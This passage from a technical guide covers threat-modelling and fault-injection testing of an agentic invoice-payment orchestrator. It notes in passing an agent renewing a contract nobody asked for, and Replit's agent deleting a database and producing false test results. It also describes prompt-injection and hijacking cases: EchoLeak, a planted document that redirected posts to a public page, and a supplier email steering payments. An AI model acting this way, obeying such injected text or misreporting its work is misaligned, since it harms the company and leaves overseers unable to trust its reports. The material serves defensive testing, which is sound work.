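An agent's access can also exceed its authority even when no permissions are hidden. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A useful map therefore shows what the task authorises next to what the credentials allow.

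### What can be undone, and what has a limit

OpenAI suggests judging an agent partly by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. To find it, the analyst marks each action the agent can take as reversible or irreversible, and notes any limits on how often the agent can take it and on what scale.

| Action within the orchestrator's reach | Can the company undo it? | Limit on rate | Limit on amount |
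|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | only if the bank or the recipient returns the money | 600 an hour | $5,000 each, no total |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | yes, if the old details survive, but not the payments made meanwhile | none | none |
| Save a false note | yes, once someone finds it | none | none |
| Send an email as the accounts department | no | none known | any recipient |
| Read the mailbox and suppliers' prices | no, if the contents then leave the company | none known | everything stored there |

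The table should include reading, even though it changes nothing, because disclosure cannot always be undone, as OpenAI points out. A "Yes" in the second column should mean that a named person knows how to reverse the action and has tried it.

Repeated actions can add up to a large total even when each one is within its limit. An orchestrator that cannot pay $50,000 at once can pay $5,000 ten times, and the payment tool will accept all ten calls in a minute.

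### The $24 million ceiling

The limits in the first row are enough to calculate the company's exposure through payments. On an ordinary day, 50 invoices an hour at an average of $2,000 come to $100,000 an hour, or $800,000 in eight hours, but the limits permit much more.

| | In one hour | In an 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flow (50 payments an hour at $2,000) | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Permitted ceiling (600 payments an hour at $5,000) | $3 million | $24 million |
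| Permitted ceiling with a $1 million daily cap | $1 million | $1 million |

The $24 million ceiling is 30 times the normal flow, because the tool accepts 12 times the usual number of calls and each can be 2.5 times the average amount. Nobody at the company chose that total, which results from two settings that may each have seemed reasonable to whoever chose them. The limit on calls was meant to prevent the tool from overloading, and the limit on amounts was meant to spare managers from approving small invoices.

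The figure assumes that the payment tool stops accepting calls outside working hours and that the company has enough money to cover the payments. The analyst should check both assumptions. The ceiling rises to $72 million a day if the tool runs all night, but payments would stop sooner if the account ran out.

A daily cap of $1 million reduces the ceiling by a factor of 24 and still leaves room for the normal $800,000. The spare $200,000 covers another 100 average invoices, so someone would need to raise the cap on a day with more than 500. At full speed, a runaway orchestrator would reach the cap after 200 payments, or 20 minutes. Legitimate payments would then stop too, which is inconvenient but makes the problem hard to miss.

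The cap does not distinguish good payments from bad ones. An attacker who redirects ordinary payments to another account, leaving their number and size unchanged, can steal up to $800,000 a day without reaching the cap. The cap also resets each morning, so the total loss depends on how many days pass before someone notices.

OpenAI recommends putting a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the cap belongs in the payment tool or at the bank. Telling the orchestrator in its instructions to stay below $1 million is not enough, because a mistaken or hijacked orchestrator may ignore them. The tool should also deduct each payment from the remaining allowance before it sends the money, as *Bounded Agents* requires for its budgets. Otherwise two payments made at the same moment could each use the last $5,000. Whether the cap should come before other changes depends on the ranking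 of weak points.

### Two quick screens

A full graph takes time, but two simpler tests can show which workflows need one most urgently. The first is whether a workflow has the combination behind EchoLeak, which Willison (2025) named in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Users often create this combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, though one tool may be enough. A connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

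The trifecta test covers only data theft. The invoice workflow fails it because the workflow reads private records and strangers' emails, and its email reader has inherited permission to send messages. If the workflow could not send messages out, as its design document states, it might pass the test and still be able to pay out $24 million.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision may have no more than two of these properties in a session:

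- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could avoid the combination by reading only mail from trusted senders, having no access to real private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft. An agent's permissions may also change partway through a session. For example, it could lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

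Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it now counts changing something as a danger alongside leaking data. The invoice workflow reads suppliers' emails, uses bank details and makes payments, so it has all three properties and should not run unsupervised under the rule. An analyst has to apply the rule to the orchestrator together with everything it commands. Checking each worker's intended role separately would miss the problem, because the email reader would have only the first two properties and the payment-preparation worker only the last two, so both would pass.

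The company could use Meta's idea of trusted recipients and pay only into accounts that a clerk has confirmed. But the supplier-records worker can edit those accounts through its shared login, so the company would have to remove that permission first.

Passing either test leaves several dangers in place. Meta notes that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or hallucinations. People may also approve an action without reading the warning. The rule treats a fresh context window as a new session, but if the agent begins by loading old notes that include a stranger's claim, that claim carries over into the new session.

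A filter for suspicious text doesn't make it safe to leave untrustworthy inputs off the list. Willison distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. He also cites research in which attackers who adapted their methods defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

Burke adds that specialists disagree about which three properties belong in the trifecta. Some include the speed of agents or their ability to improve themselves. A company that reports passing the test should therefore state which version it used.

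### How a map goes wrong

The most common temptation is to draw the map from documents, which is risky because the built workflow may not follow them. *The Insecure Agent Workflow Layer* describes a March 2026 test in which a security researcher gave a coding agent a specification for a customer-support workflow and had it build two versions in different software frameworks. The specification called for review before posts to a public status page and approval before anyone received new access rights. Both versions created approval requests, but neither waited for an answer. One posted its message to the public page four seconds after requesting approval, and the other granted access while the request was still pending.

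A map based on the specification would have shown human approval at both points. The data connections had a similar fault. Every tool for reading records offered a version with sensitive fields removed, but neither workflow used those versions. In one run, a placeholder for a secret access key ended up in an internal channel.

One person tested these two prototypes, so the results don't show how often working systems have such faults. They do suggest a simple test, in which the analyst submits a harmless request, leaves the approval pending and checks whether the action goes ahead anyway. The invoice company could try this with a $5,001 payment to one of its own accounts.

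Indirect paths are easier to miss than false approvals. In the same test, the researcher changed one version so that the language model used retrieved documents to decide where to send an update. He then added a document that looked like a routine legal instruction to publish all updates on an incident. After a neutral request for an update, the workflow posted to the public page, whereas it had posted internally without the document. Cruder attempts failed, including a direct order to ignore previous instructions. The system had labelled the document as imported from outside, but the code dropped the label before passing the text to the model.

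The component diagram showed no connection between the document store and the public page. To find paths that the diagram omits, the analyst lists each decision the orchestrator makes and all the text in its input at that moment. In the invoice workflow, the decision to pay depends on the email reader's report, the supplier record, any notes and the result of the match. Anyone who can write to one of these can influence the payment.

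Even an accurate map goes out of date. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a different environment to run in. The analyst may not hear of every such change, so it is worth comparing the map with the logs regularly. Any connection that appears in the logs but not on the map is an omission to correct. A connection that appears on the map but not in the logs may still exist, because an orchestrator may hold a permission for months before first using it.

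## Choosing the failure scenarios to test

A map of what the orchestrator can reach doesn't show how it might go wrong, so the analyst also chooses failure scenarios to test. The set has to be limited, because each test takes many runs and someone has to read the results. Each scenario must be specific enough for a tester to reproduce. For example, a tester can stage "The orchestrator pays an account that nobody has confirmed", but "The agent makes a mistake" is too vague.

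Teams can draw scenarios from published catalogues of threats or from the orchestrator's own decisions. Catalogues are good for finding attacks a team would not have thought of, while working from the decisions is better for finding errors specific to the business.

### The published catalogues

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats to agents, with example scenarios and countermeasures for each. The analyst identifies the relevant threats by answering six yes-or-no questions.

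| Does the system... | Threats to consider if it does |
|---|---|
| work out its own steps? | manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions nobody can trace |
| rely on stored memory? | poisoned memory; false statements that spread |
| act through tools? | misused tools; excess privileges; overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; compromised components |
| rely on authentication? | impersonation |
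| need people in order to work? | overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users |
| use several agents? | poisoned messages between agents; people exploiting delegation; rogue agents |

For the invoice workflow every answer is yes, so the questions rule nothing out. The example scenarios are more useful. In one, hidden text causes an office assistant to replace a vendor's bank details with an attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the transfer. In the other two, a fraudster targets an agent that processes expense claims, either by submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent treats them as normal, or by sending reviewers thousands of minor approval requests so that they approve a large one without proper scrutiny. The invoice company could use all three with few changes.

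OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to systems with several agents. *Case Studies*, which draws on the guide, presents its scenarios as plausible templates rather than actual incidents. *Agentic Risk Factors*, also derived from the guide, describes how random variation in a model's output changes the retrieval, then the tool call, then the audit trail. A tester should therefore expect repeated runs with the same email to leave different evidence.

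OWASP's shortest list is its Top 10 for agentic applications, published in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list's headings and links most of them to a known incident or demonstration, such as EchoLeak for "agent goal hijack". OWASP describes the list as a starting point. It makes a good agenda for a first meeting with managers who will not read a 50-page taxonomy, and a quick check, once the scenarios are chosen, that no well-known category is missing.

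MAESTRO organises threats by where they arise. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agentic system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents meet users and business applications. Each layer has its own list of threats. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* recommends examining each layer in turn, then looking for paths that cross them.

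Threats that cross layers matter most for an orchestrator. A false supplier note belongs to the data layer, the payment it causes belongs to the ecosystem layer, and the log that should reveal the payment belongs to the observability layer. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code scanner that flagged a risky database query but missed that the query's values came from a language model, which had taken them from unchecked user input. According to the article, adding the layers to the analysis changed what the scanner could detect. MAESTRO suits a company that builds and hosts most of its own system, because one that buys its model and framework would spend much of the exercise on layers it cannot change.

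MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on its ATT&CK catalogue. ATLAS distinguishes tactics (an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as gaining initial access) from techniques (ways to achieve that goal, such as prompt injection). An analyst can build a hijacking scenario by choosing a technique for each stage and putting them in order. ATLAS is of little help with scenarios where the orchestrator errs without an attacker's involvement, because it catalogues attacks.

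### What a year of attacks changed

When Microsoft published its taxonomy of agentic failures in April 2025, the list was largely a forecast. It rested on interviews, threat-modelling exercises and some early experience. The June 2026 revision draws on 12 months of red teaming, in which Microsoft's specialists attacked deployed systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* explains the seven additions:

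- compromised plugins, tool descriptions and other outside components;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent;
- agents that claim a false identity or inflated permissions, which the orchestrator accepts;
- attacks through what an agent sees on a screen;
- material planted early in a session that biases later steps;
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools;
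- disclosure of how the system works.

The the weakness that the red team exploited most consistently, bypassing human approval, was already in the 2025 version. The attackers wore reviewers down with requests, or split an action into steps that each seemed too small to review. In several tests, an outside input led to serious harm with no human involvement after somebody had started the agent. The invoice company should therefore include a scenario in which its $5,000 approval fails, perhaps because the approver reads only the orchestrator's summary of the payment.

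Disclosure also mattered because many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system, which the attackers often obtained by asking. In the invoice workflow, a stranger could email to ask how large an invoice has to be before a person reviews it. The email reader, which has inherited permission to send messages, might answer.

Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "very high" and gives no counts. A red team also chooses its own attacks, so its most successful method may not be the one criminals use most. The findings are still better evidence than a forecast because the attacks worked on real systems.

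Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, instead look for possible failures, whether or not anyone has observed them. They propose 17 additions to OWASP's guide and judge that it omits ten of them and covers seven only partly. Several of the failures they describe can happen without an attacker. In "goal drift", a task changes slightly at each hand-off. In "reasoning collapse", a planner passes on vague subgoals and the next agent attempts actions that make no sense.

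In one proposed scenario, a security filter that rewrites messages removes a detail that the next agent needs. If a filter deleted the word "not" from "we have not changed banks", for example, it would cause the error it was meant to prevent. The two researchers offer such cases as possibilities and don't estimate how often they happen.

### How much the catalogues cover

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic material ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage, and first for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation. Five threats were not covered by any framework. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism (random variation between runs), with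 an average score of 1.231.

The paper also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, which seems to contradict the 65.3%. The scoring scale probably explains the discrepancy. If scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average divided by the maximum, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Rescaled so that no coverage counts as 0%, OWASP's material would score (1.96 − 1) / 2, or 48%, which is just under half.

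The list of threats is less reliable than the precision of the scores implies. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidates, one certified specialist did the first review, and some near-duplicates remained. For example, one entry covers tools that run unseen in several kinds of interface, including inline suggestions, and another covers the same problem in inline suggestions alone. A framework that addresses this problem can get credit twice. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded threats already known from single-agent systems, so the scores don't measure how well a framework covers those.

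OWASP's taxonomy is still a reasonable first choice because of its lead and its worked examples. The low score for non-determinism is a useful warning that a list of attacks can easily omit intermittent errors, such as an orchestrator that fails to apply a rule in one run out of fifty.

### Four questions about one decision

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from decisions instead of known threats. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed it for safety engineering because they believed that inadequate control often causes accidents even when every component works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then diagrams each controller with the actions it can order and the feedback it receives. For each action, the analyst asks four questions about when it would be unsafe.

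In the invoice workflow, the orchestrator is the controller, the workers' reports are its feedback, and the action is "release payment". The losses to prevent are money reaching the wrong party and suppliers going unpaid.

| When would "release payment" cause harm? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The orchestrator holds a valid invoice for a confirmation that has already arrived | A late fee, or a supplier who stops delivering |
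| Given when wrong | The bank details have changed and no clerk has confirmed them | The money goes to the wrong account |
| Given too early or too late | The payment leaves before the invoice-matching worker reports that half the goods are missing | The company pays for goods it never received |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Payments to a wrong account continue after a clerk has reported it | A small loss grows |

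The last question applies to actions that continue over time. A single payment doesn't, so the example treats the day's payments as one continuous run. If the run stopped too soon, the orchestrator might pay 30 of an hour's 50 invoices and report that it had finished.

The analyst then looks for causes. STPA focuses particularly on the controller's picture of the process, which for an orchestrator is the text in its input. The orchestrator might pay an unconfirmed account because that text omits the confirmation rule, because a worker wrongly reported that a clerk had confirmed the details, or because an email gave it a different aim. Only the last cause requires an attacker, and the analyst could identify the unsafe payment before knowing whether an attacker was involved.

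In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older engineering method, the analyst starts by listing each part of the system, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. In many versions, the analyst also scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. For example, a team might score an outdated account number from the supplier-records worker 6 for severity, 3 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives 144.

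FMEA can miss failures that arise between parts. The supplier-records worker may correctly return the newest account on file, while the orchestrator assumes that a clerk has confirmed every account on file. The payment then goes to an unconfirmed account, although neither part has malfunctioned. A careful FMEA team could still catch this by listing the orchestrator's assumption as a separate failure. STPA makes the omission less likely because it starts with the payment. FMEA adds a detection score, which requires the team to consider whether anyone would notice the failure.

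In an attack tree, the analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, in this case "money reaches the attacker's account", and the ways to achieve it underneath. The attacker might get the supplier's record changed, or might get the orchestrator to accept an account number from an email. The email route works only if the email reader passes the number on and the orchestrator skips the confirmation, so preventing either one blocks it. To protect itself, the company has to block both the email route and the record change. The tree leaves out honest mistakes because it covers only the ways an attacker could reach the goal.

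These methods work well together. Testers can use STPA to identify wrong actions the orchestrator could take, then build an attack tree to show how an outsider might cause each one, using the catalogues to find branches.

### A form for the scenarios

Writing each scenario in the same form makes scenarios easier to compare and exposes gaps. The two below both involve a rule in the orchestrator's instructions that a clerk must confirm a supplier's changed bank details by telephone before the orchestrator releases a payment. The payment tool does not enforce this rule. Suppose 8 of the day's 400 invoices arrive with changed details.

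| | Flawed output: a dropped rule | Hijacking: a changed aim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | On a busy afternoon the software summarises the orchestrator's earlier input to save space, and the summary omits the rule. A supplier's email gives a sister company's account by mistake. | An attacker controls a supplier's mailbox. An invoice email adds that today's priority is to move all outstanding payments to a new shared account, which the accounts department has already confirmed. |
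| Orchestrator's wrong act | It orders payment to the new account without waiting for a clerk. | It takes moving the payments as its task and orders them, each below $5,000. |
| Path | Email reader, orchestrator, payment-preparation worker, payment tool, bank | The same, plus the supplier-records worker, which changes other suppliers' bank details through its shared login |
| Harm | About $2,000 goes to the sister company. Until the rule returns, about $16,000 a day goes out unconfirmed. | Up to $800,000 a day at the normal flow of payments, or $24 million at the payment tool's limits |
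| First visible sign | The supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoice. | The payment log shows many suppliers with one account number. |
| Who would see it | The clerk who answers suppliers' calls | Nobody has the job of reading that log. The clerk who rechecks 5% of payments sees them one at a time. |
| How it is stopped | A manager suspends payments to recently changed accounts and restores the rule. The company asks the sister company for the money. | A manager revokes the payment tool's login and calls the bank. Staff restore the old bank details and delete any saved notes before restarting. |

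The wrong act should be something a tester can find in a log, such as a payment order to a particular account, rather than "the orchestrator becomes confused". The last field should name a person with the authority and access to act, not just "a manager", and a deputy to cover holidays.

The form has exposed a problem before any test has been run. The sign of the hijacking would be in the log from the first few payments, but nobody looks there. The dropped rule could also be noticed earlier, because clerks normally receive about eight requests a day to confirm bank details, and that afternoon the requests stop. People rarely notice missing messages, so an alert for a day with no requests might reveal the error before the supplier calls.

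In the first scenario, most of the unconfirmed payments would still reach the right supplier, because most changes of bank details are genuine. Harm occurs only when the rule is missing and the account number is also wrong, so a tester who removes the rule but supplies only correct account numbers would see no loss.

### When to stop, and how lists mislead

The map shows five actions the orchestrator can take: paying, editing bank details, saving notes, sending email and reading records. Asking four questions about each action gives 20 unsafe cases, or 40 when each case is considered both as an error and as a hijacking. Many will be trivial, such as reading a price list too late, and the analyst can drop them. Where several cases share the same wrong act, the same path to it and the same means of stopping it, one scenario can represent them all.

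The analyst then goes through a catalogue and adds a scenario only if an entry suggests a new wrong act or a new path to an existing one. When a whole catalogue yields no new scenarios, it is reasonable to stop looking and begin testing. This doesn't prove that the set is complete, and any change to the map may require new ones.

Teams can undermine this process by marking failures as covered without working through a scenario. For example, a reviewer might write "goal manipulation: covered by the email filter" without naming an email, a payment or a person. Microsoft warns against using its taxonomy as a compliance checklist and recommends asking, for every entry, whether the failure can occur in the system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. A reviewer who cannot fill in the scenario form has not answered those questions.

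Duplicate entries make a list of scenarios look more thorough than it is. OWASP's scoring system has a separate list of ten agentic risks, with different headings from the Top 10. OWASP's publications also classify one incident differently. Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the case under rogue agents, while OWASP's taxonomy, updated the same month, puts it under supply-chain attacks. Both labels are defensible, but a team that counts labels might record one scenario as two, which it can avoid by counting distinct paths instead.

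Ordinary error is the most serious omission. OWASP's model of the expense-claims workflow lists nine threats, and all nine involve an attacker or a compromised agent. None covers an agent that simply misreads a receipt. The taxonomy's entry on false statements that spread from agent to agent would be a natural place to include honest mistakes, but all four of its example scenarios begin with an attacker.

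Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes that need no adversary. Errors can cascade, messages can lose information, and agents built on similar models can fail on the same input. Agents can also endorse each other's mistakes, misjudge what another agent knows, or pursue conflicting goals. In July 2025, they wrote that most organisational risks came from unreliable agents rather than strategic deception. This was a judgement rather than a count of incidents, and models have improved since, but it is still a good reason to pair every hijacking scenario with one in which the orchestrator does the same wrong thing by accident.

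## Simulating flawed outputs from the orchestrator

A tester can check the predictions in a written scenario by causing the orchestrator's mistake in a test copy of the workflow and observing the effects. Engineers call this fault injection, and have long used it on hardware and networks because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In an agentic workflow, the tester usually alters a message from the orchestrator to its workers, since that is how its mistakes reach them.

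### Following one altered message

Suppose the invoice company wants to test the dropped-rule scenario, in which a summary of the orchestrator's earlier input omits the rule that a clerk must confirm changed bank details. The company builds a copy of the workflow with the same models and instructions, but invented suppliers and a payment tool that records orders without sending money. A tester prepares 100 invoices, each with a wrong new account number.

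The tester chooses the message to alter, here the summary, and runs every invoice twice, once with the original summary and once with the rule removed, keeping everything else the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran agentic workflows more than 29,000 times to study such faults. They passed even the unaltered messages through the software that makes the alterations, so that the software could not cause a difference in the results.

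Next, the tester compares the message sent with the message received to confirm that the alteration arrived. A run may end before it reaches the chosen point, in which case its result is not evidence of the fault's effect. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never took effect, and the researchers excluded those runs.

The tester then follows the altered message from agent to agent and notes whether each one repeats, corrects, questions or ignores the error. The final result alone is not a reliable sign of how the agents handled it. In one follow-up experiment, every run of a workflow with a backup path succeeded, even though an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of the runs.

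Zhou and colleagues count a failure as caused by the fault only if the same task succeeded without the fault. Invented results for the 100 invoices illustrate this count.

| Stage | Invoices left |
|---|---|
| Test invoices with a wrong new account number | 100 |
| The workflow waits for the clerk when the summary is intact | 90 |
| The altered summary also reached the orchestrator | 86 |
| The orchestrator then orders the payment | 60 |
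| No agent or tool gives any warning | 45 |

The fault causes failures in 60 of the 86 usable pairs (70%), and 45 of those failures (75%) are silent. The failures of the 10 invoices that failed with the summary intact are not attributed to the fault, but they are a separate finding.

Some of the 60 might have failed anyway, because results vary randomly between runs. If the unaltered workflow fails on a random 10% of invoices, running it again on the same 86 would produce about 9 failures. The tester should therefore run the unaltered version at least twice, and repeat the altered version to see whether the same invoices fail each time.

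*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often the system reacts to a fault, how often the reaction repairs it, and how often the task then succeeds. For example, the payment-preparation worker might question an unfamiliar account and the orchestrator might correct the number, but the payment could still go out too late. A company that measured only task success would not know that the system had noticed and repaired the fault.

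### Errors worth inserting

An alteration should resemble something the orchestrator could plausibly have written. These five cover most of the wrong acts in the invoice scenarios.

| Alteration | Example in the invoice workflow | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | The summary omits the rule about confirming bank details | Does any agent restore the rule or ask about it? |
| Wrong fact | The payment order has the account number of a supplier with a similar name | Does the payment-preparation worker compare it with the supplier record? |
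| Wrong recipient | The orchestrator asks the email reader for bank details instead of the supplier-records worker | Does the email reader answer from an unverified email? |
| Partial content | The payment order omits a credit note that should reduce the amount | Does anyone notice that the order is incomplete? |
| False report of completion | The orchestrator tells a worker that a clerk has already confirmed the account | Does the worker look for the clerk's record? |

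Testing with crude errors makes a workflow look safer than it is. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, inserted errors into one agent's messages in six multi-agent systems. On programming tasks, the average score fell from 64.7 out of 100 without errors to 47.8 with syntax errors, and to 39.2 when the code looked sound but did the wrong thing. An obvious error sometimes improved the result, because another agent demanded a correction and the rewrite also fixed an older mistake.

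Performance also depends on how often faults occur. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of altered messages from 20% to 60%, the average programming score fell from 60.6 to 47.5. Raising the share of altered lines within a message by the same amount lowered it only to 53.8. Testers should therefore include persistent faults, such as a rule that stays missing for hours, as well as single garbled messages.

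The false report of completion is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the work. In an example from the same study, agents found a bug in a piece of code but accepted the faulty code when a comment said the bug had been fixed. According to Huang and colleagues, such comments could mislead all six systems.

### Where to make the change

A tester can intercept text when the orchestrator's model returns its answer, when one agent messages another, or when an agent calls a tool. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool for intercepting text at all three points. It is built around OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each run as a trace, made up of nested entries called spans, such as "planning phase", "orchestrator's turn"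 and "message to payment-preparation worker".

The user marks these points in an existing workflow with a few lines of code and runs a task to get an ordinary trace. A configuration file then specifies a fault and where to apply it, and the user runs the task again. The affected span appears in the same place as before, with added labels for the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. Each message span carries a digital fingerprint of its content, so the user can see at once where the two runs diverge.

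| Point of interception | Faults that llmmas-otel can insert |
|---|---|
| Agent sends a message | delay, loss, truncation |
| Agent receives a message | delay, loss |
| Tool call | delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed result |
| Model call | delay, usage limit, timeout, network error, malformed answer |

Apart from truncation, which produces partial content, these are mostly technical breakdowns. None replaces a correct account number with a wrong one. The software accepts new fault types, so the invoice company could add its own, but it would have to write and check them itself.

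Seyedghorban and colleagues have so far tested the tool only with delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition and added a one-second delay at a single point. In a simple system with two agents, runs took about 1.1 to 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system that imitates a software company, the average increase was 48 seconds after a delayed model call and 59 seconds after a delayed message. The median increases were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs dominate the averages, and ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the increase. The experiment still shows that the tool can insert a fault into a working system and measure the effects.

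What a test measures depends on where the tester intervenes. If the tester alters a message after the orchestrator has sent it, the orchestrator's history still contains the correct version, and it may detect the discrepancy when the worker reports back. An orchestrator that had made the mistake itself would have no correct version for comparison. To simulate a flawed output faithfully, the tester should alter the model's answer before the software stores it in the orchestrator's history. Altering the tool call tests only whether the payment tool would stop a bad order, whatever its cause.

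Another approach is to change what the orchestrator reads and let it make the mistake itself, as in the dropped-rule test. This is more natural but harder to control. When Huang and colleagues instructed an agent based on GPT-3.5 to put errors in 20% of its lines of code, it put them in 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, the average was 9.5%, and one result exceeded 90%. For measured comparisons they therefore used a separate program that rewrote messages directly.

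### Fifteen faults in three systems

Jia and colleagues combined these approaches in a framework with 15 types of fault.

| Method | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Change the instructions before the run | conflicting roles, orders to trust another agent blindly, contradictory task instructions, vague task instructions |
| Rewrite an agent's output or history during the run | a plan that nobody can carry out, lost critical information, false statements, wrong tool, wrong value passed to a tool, badly formatted tool call, lost memory, over-compressed context |
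| Redirect or repeat messages | messages that loop back to their sender, floods of copies, messages sent to unrelated agents |

They tested the faults on three systems, running each on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes programming work down a line of specialist agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and sends poor ones back. In Camel, one agent instructs another to shop on a simulated website. To score a system, they took the tasks it completes without the fault and measured the share it still completes with the fault.

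| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that nobody can carry out | 44% to 56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| Contradictory or vague task instructions | at most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Orders to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Of these, faulty plans and instructions most closely resemble a mistake by an orchestrator. They do much less damage in the system that checks its answers and tries again. However, the low scores for vague instructions are partly a result of the test's design. If "sort by revenue, descending" becomes "organise the data appropriately", no agent can work out the original request by reasoning. It could only ask the user.

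A better model will not necessarily solve the problem of blind trust. Jia and colleagues told the judging agent to accept another agent's work without checking it, then inserted errors into that work. GPT-5 mostly obeyed, but DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway and so caught errors. GPT-5, the stronger model, did better with some other faults. When the researchers inserted false statements into MetaGPT, it completed 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

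A company can't conclude from this result that weaker workers are safer, because a reversal this large appeared in only one system under one fault, with one run per task. But the result suggests a test in which the orchestrator tells the payment-preparation worker that a clerk has approved everything and that it doesn't need to check further. The tester could repeat this with several models in the worker's role and compare them.

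Errors in tool calls were mostly harmless in MetaGPT and Table-Critic because the tool returned an error message and the agent tried again. This would not protect against a valid account number that belongs to the wrong supplier, since the payment tool would accept it.

### Which structure copes best

The invoice workflow has a leader and four workers, which most people would call a hierarchy. Two studies disagree about whether this structure is an advantage.

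Huang and colleagues tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text grading, with one faulty agent at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones, although the paper's summary gives these figures as percentages. Zhou and colleagues altered, delayed or removed messages in three workflows and found, in contrast, that the hierarchical workflow was much less resilient than the flat one. The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

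The two teams use the same words for different arrangements.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or sequential | Agents pass work one way along a chain | Planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker in a chain |
| Flat | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | The same chain, plus a direct path from the worker to the decision-maker |
| Hierarchical | A leader or judge oversees agents that work on the same problem | A supervisor delegates to one worker and receives its results |
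| Main fault | Errors in one worker's output | Lost, late or altered messages, mostly at the last hand-off of evidence |

In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, the senior agent typically saw several versions of an answer, so it could reject a bad one. The supervisor in the other study depended on one worker's message and had no other source if that message disappeared.

The placement of the faults also favoured the flat workflow. Its extra path begins after the worker has produced the evidence, and five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the hand-off that this path bypasses. When that hand-off failed completely, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's. When the lost message was an earlier request or a tool's result, the difference was at most 0.7 points. If the researchers had divided the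 lost messages equally among these three points in the workflow, the average advantage would have been about 22 percentage points.

Other results from Zhou and colleagues point to the same explanation. In tasks on a website's administration pages, the worker reads one table after another, so the agents can get another chance to look even though the sequential and hierarchical workflows have no extra path. In those two workflows, 110 runs lost one of these tables. The agents received a later table in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

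The researchers also tested the limits of a second path by adding a check that rejects bad evidence and requests a replacement. When a fault corrupted both the first delivery and the replacement, the sequential workflow failed in all 18 runs and the flat one succeeded in all 18. When the fault also reached the second path, both workflows failed every time. Resending corrupted evidence did not help either, because recovery required rereading the original source.

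Jia and colleagues found some support for this in other systems. When they removed critical information from messages, MetaGPT still completed over 90% of its tasks, because its agents could find the missing details in a shared pool of messages. Camel, which has no such pool, completed about 67%. MetaGPT's resilience here probably comes from the pool rather than from greater overall robustness, since it did much worse than Camel when agents had conflicting roles.

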